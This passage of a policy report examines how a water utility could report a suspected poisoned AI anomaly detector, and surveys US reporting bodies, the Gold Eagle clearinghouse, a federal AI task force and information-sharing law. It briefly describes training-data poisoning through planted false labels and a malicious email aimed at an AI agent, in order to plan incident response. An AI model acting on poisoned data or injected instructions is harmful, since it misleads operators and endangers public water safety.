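The plant should tell the vendor first, since the vendor may have sold the same detector to others. It can also report to CISA, the FBI and WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing center.

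Pooled reports can reveal an attack that no single plant could recognize. Suppose 40 utilities use the detector, and for ordinary reasons each has a 5% chance of a noticeable drop in accuracy in any month. On average, two of them see a drop each month. If eight see one in the same month, the chance of that many or more occurring by coincidence is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{40-k}\approx 0.0007$$

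or about one month in 1,400. The cause might still be a heat wave or a bad update from the vendor rather than an attacker, but somebody should look for it.

The benefit shrinks quickly when few utilities take part. If only ten of the 40 share their results and two of them see a drop, the proportion is the same, but chance alone would produce at least two drops in about one month in 12, which is too often to justify an investigation.

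### Guidance on sharing and response

CISA released its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook's processes, which CISA describes as voluntary, cover how members can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, what legal protections apply, and what CISA will do with the information it receives. AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft in a simulated incident, the second of two in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

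The playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident includes an event that "imminently jeopardizes" a system, and Raunak and Cihon adopted this definition for attacks on AI. The plant could therefore report the hacked contractor account even if the vendor hadn't yet used the false labels. But the playbook is about communication, so the plant still needs its own plan for repairing the detector.

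President Trump's Executive Order 14306 of June 6, 2025 directed the secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence to bring AI vulnerabilities and compromises into their agencies' existing processes by November 1, 2025. This work included tracking and responding to incidents and sharing indicators of compromise, which are traces that help others recognize the same attack. The order applies to agencies and creates no duty for a water plant or its vendor. It didn't require a public account of the results, so it is unclear how much the agencies changed.

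Indicators of compromise work less well for some AI attacks. The hash of a tampered model file lets every other user find the same file, but an indicator based on the text of a malicious email to an AI agent will not match a slightly reworded version. For attacks like the email, a description of how the attack works and which permissions it exploited would be more useful to organizations.

The AI Action Plan called for CISA to add AI to its general incident and vulnerability response playbooks, which civilian agencies have used since 2021, and for agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers during an incident. There is no clear public evidence that CISA has revised the playbooks. Without the revision, a response team could follow the general steps correctly and copy the server's disks, but not ask the vendor for the training archive.

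NIST's public work is further along, though also at an early stage. Raunak and Cihon planned separate work to update incident response for attacks on AI and to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. In their slides, they still asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were really different. The plant's early steps are much the same as after any intrusion. The main differences are in deciding what evidence to save and which version to trust.

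In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for developers and testers of highly capable agents. The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The last stage includes notifying the government. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but they don't replace a plan for attacks by outsiders.

### The AI-ISAC

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) collects threat reports from operators in one sector and sends out warnings. Water, finance and health care each have one. The AI-ISAC that the White House requested in July 2025 would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

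Six months later, the center was still under discussion. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was going through the agencies and that he knew of no completion date (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*). The government was considering several options and didn't want to duplicate private groups' existing work. Andersen also worried that companies might set up a rival center if the government designed its own badly.

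There was still no public sign of a launch in early December 2026, more than 16 months after the request.

Existing information-sharing centers may be able to handle some AI threats. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop in *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* that an AI-written phishing email may be no different from any other. If so, WaterISAC can warn utilities about it as usual. But Daniel also thought AI threats might prove fundamentally different. A poisoned language model could well be, because a bank, a hospital and a water plant may all use the same one. Each could report odd behavior to its own sector's center, and nobody would connect the three reports.

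In July 2026, CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework for meetings between government and infrastructure operators that builds on an older advisory council. Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that it includes cross-sector councils and councils for industries that don't fit the usual sectors. AI companies might fit in the latter. These councils mainly advise and coordinate, but a plant with a suspicious AI model needs someone who can receive a report and warn others quickly.

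### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The White House has moved faster to address AI models that have become very good at finding flaws in ordinary software, since attackers can use them too. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and others. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and help distribute the fixes in order of priority. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

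The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. A senior official told CyberScoop that Gold Eagle would use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to search for flaws. The clearinghouse also has a new platform, built with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where outsiders can report flaws they found using AI.

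Gold Eagle could help the water plant if a researcher finds a flaw in its pump controllers or in the software library that loads its models, since a programmer can patch either one. Gold Eagle is much less suited to the poisoned detector, which has no faulty line of code to patch. The White House asked for an AI-ISAC to share information about threats to AI security, whereas Gold Eagle mostly uses AI to secure other software.

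The law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) noted that the announcement didn't specify which companies would take part, how long they would keep findings to themselves, or whether operators had to commit to installing the patches. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said developers of open-source models were involved but didn't name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). If Gold Eagle tells large operators about a flaw a month before publishing it, a small utility runs the vulnerable software for that month without knowing. However, telling everyone at once would also alert attackers.

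### The task force and the reports it wants

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, one of which is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

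The task force is mainly a policy group, but it also plans to collect incident reports. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Emil Michael of the Pentagon is to build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told the companies they would not tolerate delayed notification. But participants at the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so the warning carried no specific penalty.

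At a meeting on November 12, AI task force members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relying on Reuters, described possible approaches but reported no decisions.

| Body | Lead | Main subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Homeland Security | Threats to AI security, shared across sectors | No public sign of a launch |
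| Gold Eagle | Treasury | Software flaws, especially those that AI finds | Operating since July |
| Super Intelligence Force | Director of national intelligence | Policy on AI risk and reports from AI developers | Due to finish in February 2027 |

None of these gives the plant an obvious place to report a poisoned detector. For now, CISA and WaterISAC are still its best options.

In August, Cairncross defended the voluntary approach by arguing that AI regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours (CyberScoop, *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*, 2026). That worry is reasonable for rules that require particular defenses, but weaker for reporting rules. Defense contractors have had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours for about a decade, and the rule has lasted through many changes in how attackers work because it doesn't list their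 methods. In 2022 Congress also told CISA to write an incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA was still preparing it in February 2026.

### CISA's lost staff and its absence from the task force

CISA's staff cuts have made it harder for partners to know with whom they should share threat intelligence, an industry source told Axios (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). More than a thousand people have left the agency, including key experts on AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reported in June. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said the agency had lost a third of its staff and that the White House had proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget.

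A smaller staff at CISA hinders incident investigation more than automated information sharing. Software can send a malicious file's hash to thousands of organizations in seconds, but working out whether a water plant's detector has drifted or been poisoned takes an expert who understands both models and treatment plants. CISA probably never had many such experts.

President Trump gave the new task force the job of coordinating the government's work with infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). That overlaps heavily with CISA's job as national coordinator for critical infrastructure, yet the announcement did not mention CISA. A month later, experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with operators without the agency.

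Andersen, who became CISA's acting director, insisted in June that the agency was ready to play a leading role, and pointed out that its name appears throughout the June executive order. CISA is still involved in AI security through its contributions to Gold Eagle and the October practices, which it helped write. It may also have a part in the task force's work, although it has been absent from public discussion of the task force.

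The critics still have the better argument on infrastructure. Clayton's office coordinates intelligence agencies, the Treasury's closest ties are to banks, and neither regularly deals with water utilities. The task force has a subcommittee for private infrastructure operators. Giving CISA a formal role there would address much of the criticism with little effort, though it wouldn't replace the experts who left.

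### Legal protection for sharing

A company may worry that customers will sue it for sharing threat data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk. It authorizes companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability when they share in the ways it permits. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. If the data comes from the plant's email assistant, that could mean reviewing months of customers' messages.

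The act protects against lawsuits over sharing threat information, but not over the failure that led to the sharing. If the poisoned detector contributed to a wrong chlorine dose, residents could still sue over the dose.

It also covers cyber threats, and an AI incident may not be one. A description of how an attacker planted false labels probably counts as a threat indicator, but a report that the detector got worse because its sensors aged probably doesn't. The plant doesn't know which problem it has during the first weeks, when a warning would help other utilities most. Congress could fix this by protecting good-faith reports of suspected attacks on AI, even if no attack turns out to have occurred.

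Congress has let even the act's existing protection lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap funding law approved on September 2, 2026 extended the act to December 11, as DiMolfetta had expected in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

In November, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries want the law's protections to last through 2035. They hope to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate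 stalemate* (2026). The standoff had lasted more than a year when *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described the industry's latest push.

If the act lapses again, companies can still share threat data, but they lose its protection for anything they share after that date. Many would probably have their lawyers review each report first. A large bank can do that in an afternoon, but a small water utility may not have a lawyer on staff and may decide to tell only its vendor.
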